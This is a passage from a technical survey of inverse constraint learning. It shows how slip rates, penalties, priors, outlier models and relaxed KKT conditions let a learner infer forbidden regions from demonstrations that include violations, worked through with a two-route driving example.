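The drawback of a shared penalty is that violations of one constraint can lower the estimated penalty for another. Suppose that drivers crossed X once in 20 trips, and never crossed another forbidden region Y in 20 trips past it, where the shortcut also saved 2. At β = 1, separate estimates would give 4.94 for X and no upper limit for Y. A shared penalty fitted to one violation in 40 trips would be 5.66 for both, so the crossing of X lowers the estimate for Y. Papadimitriou and Brown point out that hitting a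 pedestrian is more serious for a car than brushing a tree branch, and they give each type of constraint its own weight.

### The neural feasibility function is a penalty too

BICRL mainly suits problems with a limited number of discrete states. For continuous ones, Anwar and colleagues put the neural feasibility function φ into the likelihood in place of the all-or-nothing test. A trajectory's score φ(τ) is the product of the scores of its steps, and its probability becomes

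P(τ) = exp(βR(τ)) φ(τ) / Z,

where Z is again the normalising sum. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the demonstrations as likely as possible, following the gradient

(average of ∇ log φ(τ) over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇ log φ(τ) over the imitation policy's trajectories).

Here ∇ is the direction in parameter space that increases the quantity after it fastest. The first term raises φ and the second lowers it, and training stops changing φ when the two terms cancel.

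The two-route example shows where that happens. Let φ be the score for crossing X, give the detour a score of 1, and keep β = 1. In terms of log φ, the upward push equals the share of demonstrations that cross X, which is 0.05, and the downward push equals the share of the policy's trips that cross X. Training starts at φ = 1, where the policy crosses X on 88% of its trips, so φ falls and the policy crosses X less often. The two pushes balance when the policy crosses X on 5% of its trips, at φ ≈ 0.007.

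That number is exp(−4.94), where 4.94 is the penalty found earlier. When β = 1, multiplying a trajectory's probability by φ has the same effect as subtracting −ln φ from its reward, so the network has in effect learned a finite penalty. For any β, φ = exp(−βp), so φ still confounds carelessness with the penalty. On clean demonstrations, nothing raises φ at X, so it drifts towards zero, which corresponds to an infinite penalty.

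In the fitted likelihood, φ measures how much less often people take an action than its reward would lead them to. This differs from the usual reading, found in the benchmark paper by Liu and colleagues, of φ as the probability that an action is safe. If 15 of the 20 trips had crossed X, the fitted φ would be 0.41, because an unconstrained driver would have crossed slightly more often. Under the usual reading, X would then have a 59% chance of being forbidden, which would be an odd conclusion about a region that three drivers in four use. To get a probability, one can infer a posterior distribution over φ, an option that *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions alongside maximum likelihood.

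Anwar and colleagues tested the network on simulated robots, including a four-legged one with 113 state dimensions, and forbade them to move more than 3 units backwards, the easier direction. With the learned constraint, the imitation policy reached the demonstrator's reward. The constraint also transferred to a different robot with a different reward, and to a copy of the original with two legs disabled. Retraining a policy at every update would have been slow, so they reweighted trajectories from an older policy and retrained only once the two policies differed too much. The results show that φ can represent a rule in a large state space, but they don't show how it behaves when people break one, because the demonstrators in these tests respected the constraint.

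### Turning φ back into a rule

To use φ as a constraint, an engineer has to turn its graded score into a rule, most obviously by picking a threshold and forbidding every action that scores below it. With β = 1, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69, so penalties of 0.7 and 70 both become absolute bans. In the case where 15 of 20 trips crossed X, the score is 0.41, so this threshold would forbid the robot from entering a region that most trips crossed.

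A threshold on single steps can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose X takes ten steps to cross, and one trip in 20 crosses it from end to end. The trips determine only the product of the ten scores, about 0.007. If the network gives each step the same score, that score is 0.61, which is above the threshold, so the threshold allows every step and therefore the whole forbidden crossing.

The alternative is to give the policy a budget for violations. Anwar and colleagues define the cost of a trajectory as 1 − φ(τ), where φ(τ) is the product of the network's scores for each step, and require the imitation policy to keep its average cost below a small number α. They cannot set α to zero, because the network's scores never quite reach 1 and no policy would qualify. Long trajectories make this worse. If each of a thousand permitted steps scores 0.999, the product is 0.37, so a trajectory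 with no violations has a cost of 0.63.

A budget also loses information about how severe a violation is. The cost of a trajectory can't exceed 1, so a penalty of 5 gives a cost of 0.993 and a penalty of 50 gives a cost of practically 1. If the budget allows an occasional violation, the policy will commit it where the gain is largest, almost regardless of the harm.

When demonstrations contain violations, a budget can change what the network learns. The calculation that gave φ ≈ 0.007 assumed an imitation policy that follows the likelihood, where φ acts as a penalty. A policy under a budget α crosses X as often as the budget permits, on a share α/(1 − φ) of trips, up to the unconstrained 88%. With α = 0.01 and φ = 0.007, the policy can cross X on only about 1% of trips, fewer than the demonstrators' 5%, so training raises φ until the policy reaches 5%, at φ = 0.8. With α = 0.1, the policy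 crosses X on at least 10% of trips however low φ goes, so training drives φ towards zero.

The same 20 trips can therefore give a score of 0.007, 0.8 or nearly 0, depending on how the engineer trains the imitation policy. With clean demonstrations, the choice hardly matters in this example, since φ goes to zero in all three cases. When the data contain violations, φ is hard to interpret without knowing the budget, and a budget below the violation rate can make behavior that a real constraint forbids look mostly permitted.

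### A price can be paid

A robot that gives the rule a penalty of 4.94 will enter X whenever the shortcut saves more than that. The demonstrators never faced such a choice, because their shortcut saved only 2. Nothing in their record shows that they would have accepted a violation to save 5 or 50. The robot would be extrapolating from one careless trip, and its penalty would have been 7.89 under a different guess about β.

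The danger grows if a learner drops constraints altogether. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* examines this case.

The paper raises the question of whether a learner could embed constraint signals in the reward and recover them with ordinary reward inference, which would avoid much of the complexity of ICRL. Anwar and colleagues tested a similar method as a comparison, which adds the logarithm of a learned score to the reward. It matched their own method on the original tasks. On new robots it violated no constraints, but it earned less reward than an agent that knew of no constraints, apparently because it had penalised far too many states. The two methods also trained their scores differently, so the failure can't be attributed to the reward penalty alone.

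One possible reply uses Scobee's distinction between the model of the demonstrator and the rule for the robot. Once the learner concludes that X is forbidden, it can discard the penalty and give the robot an absolute ban on X.

BICRL suits this division of labour because it keeps its indicators separate from its penalty. Suppose that X has a prior probability of 50% of being forbidden, the penalty has a uniform prior from 0 to 10, and β is 1. If one of 20 trips crosses X, the odds that X is forbidden are about 2 × 10¹⁵ to 1, although the size of the penalty remains uncertain. If 15 of the 20 trips cross X, the probability that it is forbidden is 31%. An engineer who bans regions above 50% would then leave X open, whereas a threshold of 0.5 on φ would close it.

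The prior matters in the borderline case. Allowing penalties of up to 100 lowers the 31% to about 4%, because most of the prior probability is then on penalties too large to fit 15 violations. With one violation in 20, the same change still leaves odds of about 10¹⁴ to 1.

Replacing the finite penalty with a ban loses information when the violation was deliberate. If the one driver who crossed X was taking an injured passenger to hospital, the finite penalty carried real information about when the rule can justifiably be broken, and a robot with an absolute ban would refuse the same trip. If the driver just missed a turning, the finite penalty was a by-product of the model, and discarding it loses nothing.

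The Boltzmann model fits the hospital trip better than the missed turning, because it predicts more frequent violations when they gain more. At β = 1 and p = 4.94, doubling the saving from 2 to 4 raises the predicted share of violations from 5% to 28%. A driver who misses a turning by accident has no reason to miss it more often when the shortcut is better, so modelling that driver requires a slip rate that doesn't depend on reward.

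## When a violation is a slip and when it shows the region is allowed

The simplest model of accidental violations has one parameter, the slip rate q. On every trip past a forbidden region, the driver enters it by mistake with probability q, no matter how much the shortcut would save. (Earlier, q stood for the share of behaviour that a prohibition rules out. From here on it is the slip rate.) With this model, a learner can judge whether occasional slips into a forbidden region explain the log better than the region being allowed.

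### Three explanations for the same log

Take a log of n independent trips past region X, of which k cross it. If X is forbidden, each trip crosses it with probability q. If X is permitted, a Boltzmann-rational driver crosses it with probability

u = 1 / (1 + exp(−βG)),

where G is the gain, the extra reward that the route through X offers over the detour. In the two-route example G is 2 and β is 1, so u is 88%.

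The constraint may also have exceptions. X might be closed by day and open at night, or closed to everyone except ambulances. The learner then sorts the trips by context and assigns crossing X a probability of q where the rule applies and u where it does not. Researchers in norm identification, a neighbouring field that infers social rules from the behaviour of software agents, also tie rules to contexts. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, attach every prohibition to a task, such as a ban on passing through London while travelling somewhere else.

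### Refusals and crossings

Leaving exceptions aside, the log-odds for "forbidden, with slips" over "permitted", if the two were equally plausible beforehand, are

(n − k) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − u)] − k ln[u/q].

The first term counts refusals. With q = 0.05, a driver who respects the rule avoids X on 95% of trips, and a free driver avoids it on 12%. A refusal is therefore about 8 times as likely under the constraint and adds 2.08 to the log-odds. The second term counts crossings. A crossing is about 18 times as likely if X is permitted, and it subtracts 2.87. For 20 trips the total is

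41.5 − 4.94k.

Turning one refusal into a crossing lowers the log-odds of the constraint by 4.94, of which 2.94 comes from the rarity of slips and 2 is the gain multiplied by β. After one violation, the odds still favour the constraint by about 8 × 10¹⁵ to 1, the same figure that the best-fitting penalty gave. After eight violations they favour it by 7 to 1, and after nine they are 20 to 1 against it.

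A region that 40% of trips cross can still look forbidden. If X were open, about 18 of the 20 trips should have crossed it, but 12 drivers turned down the shortcut. Still, neither explanation fits eight crossings well. The slip model gives about a 3 in a million chance of eight or more, and the free model gives about a 4 in 10 million chance of eight or fewer. A learner that gets this result should look for exceptions or for differences between drivers.

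Suppose the short route gains only 0.2 instead of 2. Free drivers would then cross X on 55% of trips, so each refusal adds only 0.75 to the log-odds of a constraint. With k violations in 20 trips, the log-odds are 14.9 − 3.14k, which favours the constraint at four violations but not at five. Refusals are weaker evidence of a constraint when the short route is less tempting, because free drivers would refuse it more often too.

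With no gain at all, u is 50%, and the calculation becomes the comparison with random movement that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use.

The slip model goes wrong when X is unattractive. If only 2% of free drivers would take the route through X, a 5% slip rate implies that drivers cross X more often when it is banned, so each crossing would be evidence for the ban. One fix is to assume that drivers forget the rule on a share s of trips and choose freely on those, which gives q = su. With s at 5%, the conclusion from the two-route data still changes between eight and nine violations.

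Oren and Meneguzzi's basic algorithm drops a prohibition after one violation. To tolerate violations, they add two counters for each possible prohibition. One counts the plans that avoided a state when another plan for the same goal would have visited it, and the other counts the plans that entered it. The extended algorithm accepts the prohibition if the ratio of the first count to the second exceeds a fixed threshold, but it does not weigh either count by how much a plan would gain from entering the state.

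Suppose the threshold is 2. Seven crossings in 20 give a ratio of 1.9, so the algorithm drops the constraint, even though at a gain of 2 the likelihood ratio favours it by about 1,000 to 1. Six crossings give a ratio of 2.3, so the algorithm keeps the constraint, even though at a gain of 0.2 the odds are about 50 to 1 against it. No single threshold suits both roads. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that they ignore differences in the cost of actions, and they left a detailed evaluation to future work.

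### When nobody knows the slip rate

So far we have assumed that q is 5%. If the learner can instead choose whichever q fits best, no number of violations can count against the constraint, because setting q equal to u reproduces the free driver's behaviour exactly. For example, with 18 crossings in 20, the best fit is q = 90%, which makes the data very slightly more likely than if X were permitted.

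The same freedom lets the learner mistake a rule for its negation. Nineteen detours and one crossing fit "X is forbidden and drivers slip 5% of the time" and "the detour is forbidden and drivers slip 95% of the time" equally well. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues found this symmetry in their own likelihood, so they reject any rule that demonstrators satisfy less often than chance.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits an agent into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour, flaws included. It proves, more generally, that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. For example, a person who pursues a goal competently acts exactly like one who has the opposite goal and always chooses the worst way to achieve it.

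Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not single out the sensible explanation, because the reversed one is about equally simple and some absurd ones are simpler. They conclude that a learner needs assumptions about how people err, and that it cannot get these from behaviour alone. Inferring constraints is easier than their problem because the nominal reward is known, but it still requires at least one such assumption, a limit on q.

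The table shows how the limit affects the verdict on 20 trips when the learner may pick any slip rate up to a cap.

| Cap on the slip rate | Most violations in 20 that still favour the constraint |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6 |
| 5% | 8 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 11 |
| 50% | 14 |
| None | 20 |

The condition that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues impose amounts to the 50% cap if random choice would avoid X half the time. It stops the learner from reversing a rule, but if random choice would rarely avoid X, it could still accept a ban that drivers break on most trips.

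A prior on q has the same effect, but less abruptly. A Beta(1, 19) prior, which has a mean of 5% and allows some higher rates, moves the turning point to between ten and eleven violations. Under this prior, 18 violations give odds of about 10⁸ to 1 against the constraint. Under a uniform prior from 0 to 100%, the odds are only 6 to 1.

Another option is to build a limit on violations into the definition of a rule. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) defines an agent's prior belief in a norm as its belief that everyone complies with it at least a fraction 1 − ε of the time. On that definition, a ban that people break nine times in ten is not a norm, even if it is posted on road signs. This seems right for a newcomer who wants to fit in, but it is less suitable for safety rules, which can matter a great deal even where most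 people ignore them.

Psychologists who measure perception have a similar problem, because their subjects sometimes press the wrong button through inattention. *Active sensing during a visual perceptual decision-making task* defines the lapse rate as the probability of an error that doesn't depend on stimulus strength. Using a slip rate that doesn't depend on the gain makes the same assumption.

Researchers in that field usually cap the rate. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* allows up to 10%, more than the 6% that earlier work proposed, because elderly or neurological patients may lose attention more often. *Deficits in the pitch sensitivity of cochlear-implanted children speaking English or Mandarin* left the rate free, since some listeners could hardly do the task at all. In most cases where the fitted rate reached 50–60%, the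 listener's answers were not significantly different from chance. Likewise, a very high fitted slip rate in constraint inference usually means that the data contain little sign of a rule.

Measuring the slip rate separately is better still. *Psychophysics with children* included 16 catch trials to detect inattention, and most participants made no errors on them. In a driving log, rules the learner already knows may serve a similar purpose. If drivers run 1% of red lights, a slip rate of 30% at X would be hard to believe. This comparison assumes that people are about as careful with one rule as with another.

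### Where the violations fall

Some explanations make the same predictions on one stretch of road but different ones on others. The table gives the share of trips expected to cross X at three gains, with β = 1 and the penalty that fits one violation in 20.

| Explanation | Gain of 0.2 | Gain of 2 | Gain of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, random slips | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Forbidden, with a penalty of 4.94 | 0.9% | 5% | 28% |
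| Permitted | 55% | 88% | 98% |

Random slips are equally common everywhere. Drivers who weigh a violation against its penalty break the rule mostly where the gain is large, consistent with Oren and Meneguzzi's point that a rational agent may break a norm if it gains more than it loses. If the region is allowed, drivers use it routinely wherever doing so is worthwhile.

Trips where a driver would gain a lot from a violation distinguish slips from deliberate violations fastest. If drivers are weighing the gain against a penalty, about 11 trips at a gain of 4 would on average favour that explanation by 20 to 1. If they are slipping at random, about 17 such trips would favour slips by as much. At a gain of 0.2 it would take more than 60 trips, because both explanations predict that violations are rare.

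Comparing trips with different gains also helps when q is unknown. A constant slip rate of 90% predicts that drivers cross X on 90% of trips even when the shortcut saves almost nothing, while free drivers would cross on 55% of those trips. But if the model lets drivers forget the rule instead, a driver who forgets it on every trip acts like a free driver at every gain, so records of routes cannot reveal the rule if every driver always forgets it.

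The same person can slip at random and also give in to temptation. Psychologists fit curves that combine a part that depends on the stimulus with a constant lapse rate, and a constraint learner could do the same with the gain from a violation in place of the stimulus. But the constant part may not all be noise. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* argues that some apparent lapses are attempts to explore. A driver who tries X to find out whether anyone objects is unsure that the rule exists, unlike a driver who knows the rule and misses a turning.

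Tests on artificial data can hide these differences. A method that handles the random actions in Liu and colleagues' benchmark may still fail on drivers who speed only when they are late.

Exceptions leave a different pattern, in which the violations cluster in one kind of situation. Suppose the log contains 11 daytime trips, all by the detour, and nine night trips, all through X. A learner that ignores the time of day counts nine violations in 20 trips and infers that X is permitted. But the 11 detours add 22.8 to the log-odds of a daytime-only ban over no ban, and the night trips add nothing because both explanations allow drivers to use X at night. The odds for the daytime ban are about 8 × 10⁹ to 1. Even if the learner had searched 1,000 possible contexts and divided the odds by 1,000 to allow for it, they would still be about 8 × 10⁶ to 1.

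The same flexibility makes it easy to invent exceptions. A learner could explain any single crossing by supposing that the ban lapses at the exact time it happened. Such an exception makes that crossing about 18 times as likely as a slip rate of 5% does. If the learner could choose from more than 18 equally plausible exceptions, that improvement is no more than chance would produce. If the demonstrator crosses twice in the same context and never refuses to cross there, an exception for that context improves the fit by a factor of about 310, which is harder to attribute to having tried many exceptions.

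### Nine violations by one driver

Trips by one person are not independent, although the calculation so far treats them that way. Suppose 95% of drivers respect a rule and slip on 5% of trips, while the other 5% ignore it and choose freely. If all trips were independent, nine crossings in 20 trips would give odds of 20 to 1 against a constraint, as before.

If all nine crossings belong to one driver and the 11 detours to 11 others, the odds swing to about 250 million to 1 in favour of the constraint. One person who ignores rules explains all nine crossings at once, and the prior made such people 1 in 20, so that driver can count against the constraint by a factor of at most 20, however often they cross X. If 20 different drivers made the 20 trips, the odds are only about 7 to 1 in favour. (They no longer favour permission because allowing for rule-breakers raises the expected rate of crossings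 from 5% to about 9%.)

Repeated compliance by one person should also count for less. Eleven detours by one commuter may just reflect habit. If 5% of people would stick to the detour whatever the rules, that commuter's record favours the constraint by a factor of at most 20, whereas 11 independent detours would favour it by a factor of 8 × 10⁹. A log of 1,000 trips by one driver may therefore give weaker evidence about the rules than 20 trips by 20 drivers.

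A shared context can also link violations on different trips. If a flood closed the detour one afternoon, nine cars driving through X amount to one event. Consecutive violating steps within a trip also amount to one event. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint inference tends to recover a region larger than the failure itself, including the states from which failure can no longer be avoided. A driver who brakes too late passes through many such states after a single mistake, so a learner that counts each state as a separate violation will overstate the evidence against the constraint.

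People seem to allow for individual motives in a similar way. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, showed 200 people short stories about littering and about leaving a tray in a restaurant. Participants believed less in the norm after someone broke it, and more again if a bystander then objected. For littering, their judgements had a correlation of 0.93 with a model in which norms and personal desires both shape behaviour, and 0.46 with a model without desires. Each story involved one violation, so the experiment doesn't show how people add up repeated ones.

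A bystander's objection is strong evidence when a log records it. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and Oren describe earlier systems that depended on such sanctions to recognise norms, but route logs rarely contain any.

### Outlier models of demonstrators

A learner can also estimate how far to trust each demonstration. Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014) do this when inferring rewards in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*. They assume that most demonstrations are nearly optimal and a few are badly wrong, and they give each action its own reliability α between 0 and 1. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking it. When α is 1, this is the ordinary Boltzmann rule with β = 1. When α is near 0, the action is close to random and carries almost no information about the reward.

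The algorithm alternates between estimating the reliability α of each action under the current reward and re-estimating the reward with less weight on unreliable actions. Zheng and colleagues write α as exp(−γ²) and give γ a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The peak keeps most actions close to full reliability, and the tails let the algorithm disregard a few almost completely. A Gaussian prior did worse in their tests because its thinner tails kept the algorithm from discounting the worst demonstrations enough.

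The first test of the method used grid worlds where 10% of trajectories had an average reliability of about 0.1 and the rest about 0.9. With one α per trajectory, the method recovered the rewards more accurately than a standard Bayesian method and was better at identifying the bad trajectories. The second test used more than 3,000 taxi trips in Shenzhen, across about 500 road segments. About 10% of the training trips were by taxis that were empty or obviously taking detours. The method still predicted ordinary trips with passengers better than the alternatives did.

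The idea would apply to constraints with little change. In the two-route example, a trip with zero reliability has a 50% chance of crossing X. If 10% of trips were that unreliable and the rest obeyed an absolute ban, 5% of all trips would cross X. The learner would alternate between judging the trips under its current constraints and revising those constraints.

This procedure can confirm its own starting assumption. If the learner begins by assuming that X is forbidden, every trip that crosses X looks unreliable. Once the learner ignores those trips, the rest support the ban. The only protection is a prior that assigns low probability to unreliable trips, which acts as a soft cap on q.

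The empty taxis in the taxi data were looking for passengers, and their drivers may have chosen sensible routes for that purpose. A low reliability score only means that a trip doesn't fit the assumed goal. A constraint learner that discarded such trips as noise would lose the justified exceptions along with the slips.

Later models describe the errors in more detail. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) gives each demonstrator two parameters, a bias in how they perceive the reward and a β for how precisely they act on it. Each demonstrator's β determines how much they contribute to the shared reward estimate. This suits the case of nine violations by one driver, since a personal bias could account for all nine. The method needs a log that records who made which trip. It also can't distinguish a bias that all demonstrators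 share from a different reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani note that the true reward is not the only one that maximises their likelihood.

*Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses learned rewards to flag abnormal driving, and the method works even when the expert training data contain anomalies.

All three methods learn rewards, and no one appears to have built a constraint learner with a separate reliability for each trip or each person. The closest methods are the single compliance rate that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues estimate for a whole rule, and the one-class decision trees that tolerate a few bad examples. Recent papers on constraints, including *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) and *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*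 (2026), mostly still assume that demonstrations are safe.

### When to forbid

A robot has to act on the probability that X is forbidden, and the two possible mistakes rarely cost the same. Let a be the loss from avoiding X needlessly and b the loss from entering it when it is forbidden. If P is the probability of the constraint, forbidding X has an expected loss of (1 − P)a and allowing it has an expected loss of Pb. The robot should therefore forbid X when

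P > a / (a + b).

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the loss is 2 for a needless detour and 200 for an unsafe entry, the threshold is about 1%. In the two-route example with q = 0.05 and even prior odds, P is 4.8% after nine violations and 0.04% after ten. With the 1% threshold, the robot should keep the ban after nine violations, even though the constraint is probably not real, and lift it after ten.

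Making the loss from unsafe entry 100 times as large moved the threshold for changing the verdict by only one violation. At this gain, each further violation divides the odds by about 140, so a single violation more than offsets a hundredfold difference in losses. Raising the cap on the slip rate from 5% to 20% moved the threshold by three violations. Where there are plenty of trips past a tempting region, engineers should probably worry more about q than about the exact value of b.

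The losses matter most where demonstrations are scarce, and there choosing them amounts to choosing a default. One reason to forbid doubtful regions by default is that a detour usually wastes a little time, while an unsafe entry may do irreversible harm. Another is that robots that treat these regions as open could weaken a real rule by leaving other learners with less evidence for it. Oldenburg and Tan simulated generations of agents that learned norms from one another and repeatedly resampled which norms to follow. The agents often gave up halfway through an obligation, which left the others with less evidence that it existed, and the population eventually forgot all its original obligations.

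The argument for permitting doubtful regions is that there are many of them. With a prior of 2% and a threshold of 1%, a robot would forbid every region it had no data on, though about 980 out of 1,000 such regions would be safe. Each ban may be justified on its own, but the rule ignores how bans combine. A robot can detour around one closed road but can't reach its goal if every road is closed. A robot that stays out of X also never collects the evidence that would lead it to permit X. Avoidance can also be dangerous, since a car that refuses to cross a doubtful stretch of motorway may have to stop on the motorway.

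The threshold also depends on P being a sound probability. Oldenburg and Tan counted a norm as learned once their agent gave it a probability of at least 0.95. With five real norms in force, the agent had found 83% of them by the end, but only 32% of the norms it had learned were real. This was partly because it judged overlapping rules separately, so one real norm could make several similar ones look true. It also mistook habits for rules. For example, the river was cleaned so regularly that no one ever moved about while it was very dirty, so the agent inferred that moving about at such times was banned.

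The observer also made the opposite mistake, doubting a norm that was in force. The norm obliged farmers to pay the cleaners, but a farmer first had to catch up with a moving cleaner and often failed. After 300 steps the observer gave this norm an average probability of only 0.4, because its model could not represent someone who tries to comply and fails.

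## Relaxed optimality conditions for imperfect demonstrations

The models so far give every choice a probability, including violations, but control engineers usually work without choice probabilities. They treat a demonstration as the solution to an optimisation problem and look for constraints that would make it optimal, an approach called inverse optimal control. They also tend to state the task as minimising a cost J, such as travel time, instead of maximising a reward. (J is different from the cost c that a constraint limits.) These methods have no β to estimate, but they require a known limit on how far a demonstration may fall short of the optimum. Most of them also do not allow for demonstrations that break the constraint.

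### Cheaper trajectories must be unsafe

The simplest method builds on the 2018 rule of Chou, Berenson and Ozay that any trajectory with a lower cost than a safe, optimal demonstration must be unsafe. To map the unsafe areas, Chou and colleagues divide the space into cells, each with a value of 0 if safe or 1 if unsafe. They then sample many lower-cost trajectories that reach the same goal. An integer program, which is an optimisation over whole numbers, looks for cell values that add up to 0 along every demonstration and at least 1 along every lower-cost trajectory.

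Lower-cost trajectories provide much of the information. On a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped obstacle, four demonstrations alone left 256 possible unsafe sets, but adding the lower-cost trajectories reduced these to 3. A long unsafe trajectory is weak evidence against any one cell, because only one of its many cells has to be unsafe. Chou and colleagues therefore also alter one short stretch of a demonstration at a time. If the altered trajectory has a lower cost, the unsafe cell must lie in the altered stretch, because the rest of the trajectory follows the safe demonstration.

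When a demonstration's cost J may be up to (1+δ) times the optimum, only trajectories that cost less than J/(1+δ) are certain to be unsafe. With J = 12 and δ = 0.2, that cut-off is 10. The learner can ignore trajectories between the cut-off and J, though Chou and colleagues warn that this may leave little to learn from when δ is large. Or it can give each one a probability of being unsafe, which requires an assumption about how inefficient demonstrators tend to be. In a test with people steering a simulated car, the probability was 1 for trajectories below 0.9 times the demonstration's cost and fell linearly to 0 at the full cost. If it fell linearly from 1 at a cost of 10 to 0 at 12, a trajectory costing 11 would have a 50% chance of being unsafe. Each cell then also holds a probability, and the values along a suspect trajectory must add up to at least that trajectory's probability. The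 map learned from the human drivers had the largest error in the paper, which Chou and colleagues expected because some of the labels would be wrong.

Both options relax only the conclusions about lower-cost trajectories. The values of the cells on a demonstration must still sum to exactly 0, so the program treats everything a demonstrator did as safe.

In the two-route example, the short route through X costs 4 and the detour costs 6. With δ = 0, a single detour proves that the short route contains an unsafe cell, while the one careless trip through X proves that every cell on that route is safe. No map meets both requirements, so the program has no solution. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm dropped the constraint without warning. Having no solution is more useful, because the engineer at least learns that the data contradict the assumptions.

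A larger δ removes the contradiction, but by allowing the wrong explanation. At δ = 0.5, the cut-off for a detour falls to 6/1.5 = 4, so the short route no longer counts as unsafe. The program then accepts a map in which X is open and 19 of the 20 drivers were just inefficient.

A violation can also lead the learner to mark a safe point as unsafe. Suppose a demonstrator cuts through a forbidden cell, and the learner finds a trajectory that does better on the task objective and differs only at some other point. The new trajectory is unsafe because it passes through the same forbidden cell. But the program has already marked that cell as safe, so it marks the altered point as unsafe instead.

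### Four conditions for an optimal trajectory

Sampling lower-cost trajectories is difficult when a robot has many joints or complicated dynamics. The 2018 rule also requires demonstrations to be close to globally optimal, which is hard for a person to achieve. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) avoids both problems by requiring only local optimality, meaning that no small change would lower the cost without breaking a constraint. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions express this requirement as equations and inequalities.

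Let x be the demonstrated trajectory, J(x) its cost and g(x,θ) ≤ 0 the unknown constraint. The parameters θ might be the edges of a forbidden box. The constraint's multiplier λ measures how fast the cost would fall if the constraint were loosened slightly.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Primal feasibility | g(x,θ) ≤ 0 | The demonstration obeys the constraint. |
| Dual feasibility | λ ≥ 0 | Loosening the constraint can never raise the cost. |
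| Complementary slackness | λ g(x,θ) = 0 | The constraint affects the demonstrator only where the trajectory touches its boundary. |
| Stationarity | ∇J(x) + λ∇g(x,θ) = 0 | Wherever the demonstrator could still cut the cost, the constraint blocks the way. |

The table omits the conditions and multipliers for known constraints, such as the laws of motion. A motion planner starts from θ and solves for x and λ, whereas a constraint learner starts from x and solves for θ and λ.

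For example, suppose a driver wants to stop at position 3 on a road but must not pass an unknown line at θ. The driver minimises (x−3)² subject to x ≤ θ, and stops at 2. Stationarity gives 2(2−3) + λ = 0, so λ = 2. Because λ is not zero, complementary slackness requires the driver to be touching the line, so θ = 2. One perfect demonstration therefore locates the line exactly. If the driver had stopped at 3, λ would be 0 and the line could be anywhere from 3 onwards.

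The same reasoning can find obstacles of unknown shape. In *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021) set the unknown constraint's multiplier to zero and check at each time step whether the known constraints alone can balance the stationarity equation. If they cannot, the demonstrator must have been touching the unknown boundary at that step, and the equation also gives information about which way the boundary faces. This test relies on the demonstrator being optimal. If a driver swerves for no reason on an empty road, the equation also fails to balance, and the test would place a boundary there.

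A learner can infer less about the constraints from demonstrations that are only locally optimal. In one of the 2020 paper's examples, two demonstrations go around a box. Trajectories through the box with a lower objective value show that part of its interior is unsafe. But the KKT conditions would also fit an obstacle as thin as a line, so the learner cannot certify any area as unsafe. The paper proves more generally that, given unlimited data, locally optimal demonstrations never reveal more of the unsafe set than globally optimal ones.

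### Forgiving inefficiency

Real demonstrations rarely satisfy the equations exactly. If one driver stops at 1.9 and another at 2.0, complementary slackness requires θ to equal both numbers, and the problem has no solution. For such cases Chou and colleagues keep the two inequalities as strict requirements and move the two equations into the objective:

minimise Σ ( ‖stationarity residual‖₁ + ‖slackness residual‖₁ )

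subject to g(x,θ) ≤ 0 and λ ≥ 0 for every demonstration.

A residual is the amount by which an equation fails to hold, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values. A stationarity residual allows for a demonstrator who missed a small improvement. A slackness residual allows for one who reacted to a boundary before reaching it, as a cautious driver would. Both allow for inefficient behaviour but not for violations, because g(x,θ) ≤ 0 still has to hold for every demonstration.

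Relaxing the conditions also removes the method's guarantee. With exact demonstrations and a known form for the constraint, any state that is unsafe under every consistent θ is in fact unsafe, because the true θ is consistent with the data. With relaxed conditions, the true θ need not be the one that fits best. Chou and colleagues note that nobody knows in general how the size of the residuals relates to how suboptimal a demonstration is.

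The relaxed problem did well on five inefficient human demonstrations, which Chou and colleagues recorded in virtual reality for a robot arm serving drinks. The learner had to find 15 numbers, including the edges of the bar, the angles at which a drink would spill and the space to leave around a customer. It recovered all of the safe and unsafe regions, and the main computation took 17.2 seconds. The comparison method, which samples trajectories more efficient than the demonstrations, failed to learn that the bar top and the cabinet were unsafe. The relaxed method still assumes that the demonstrators obeyed the constraints.

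Related methods make the same assumption. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) applies the same relaxation to tasks with ordered steps, such as filling a cup before delivering it. It defines a demonstration as one that completes the task without breaking its rules, though possibly inefficiently. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) turns some of the conditions into penalties and considers all the constraints consistent with the data instead of choosing one. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) still requires each demonstration to be feasible and locally optimal.

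### Noisy recordings

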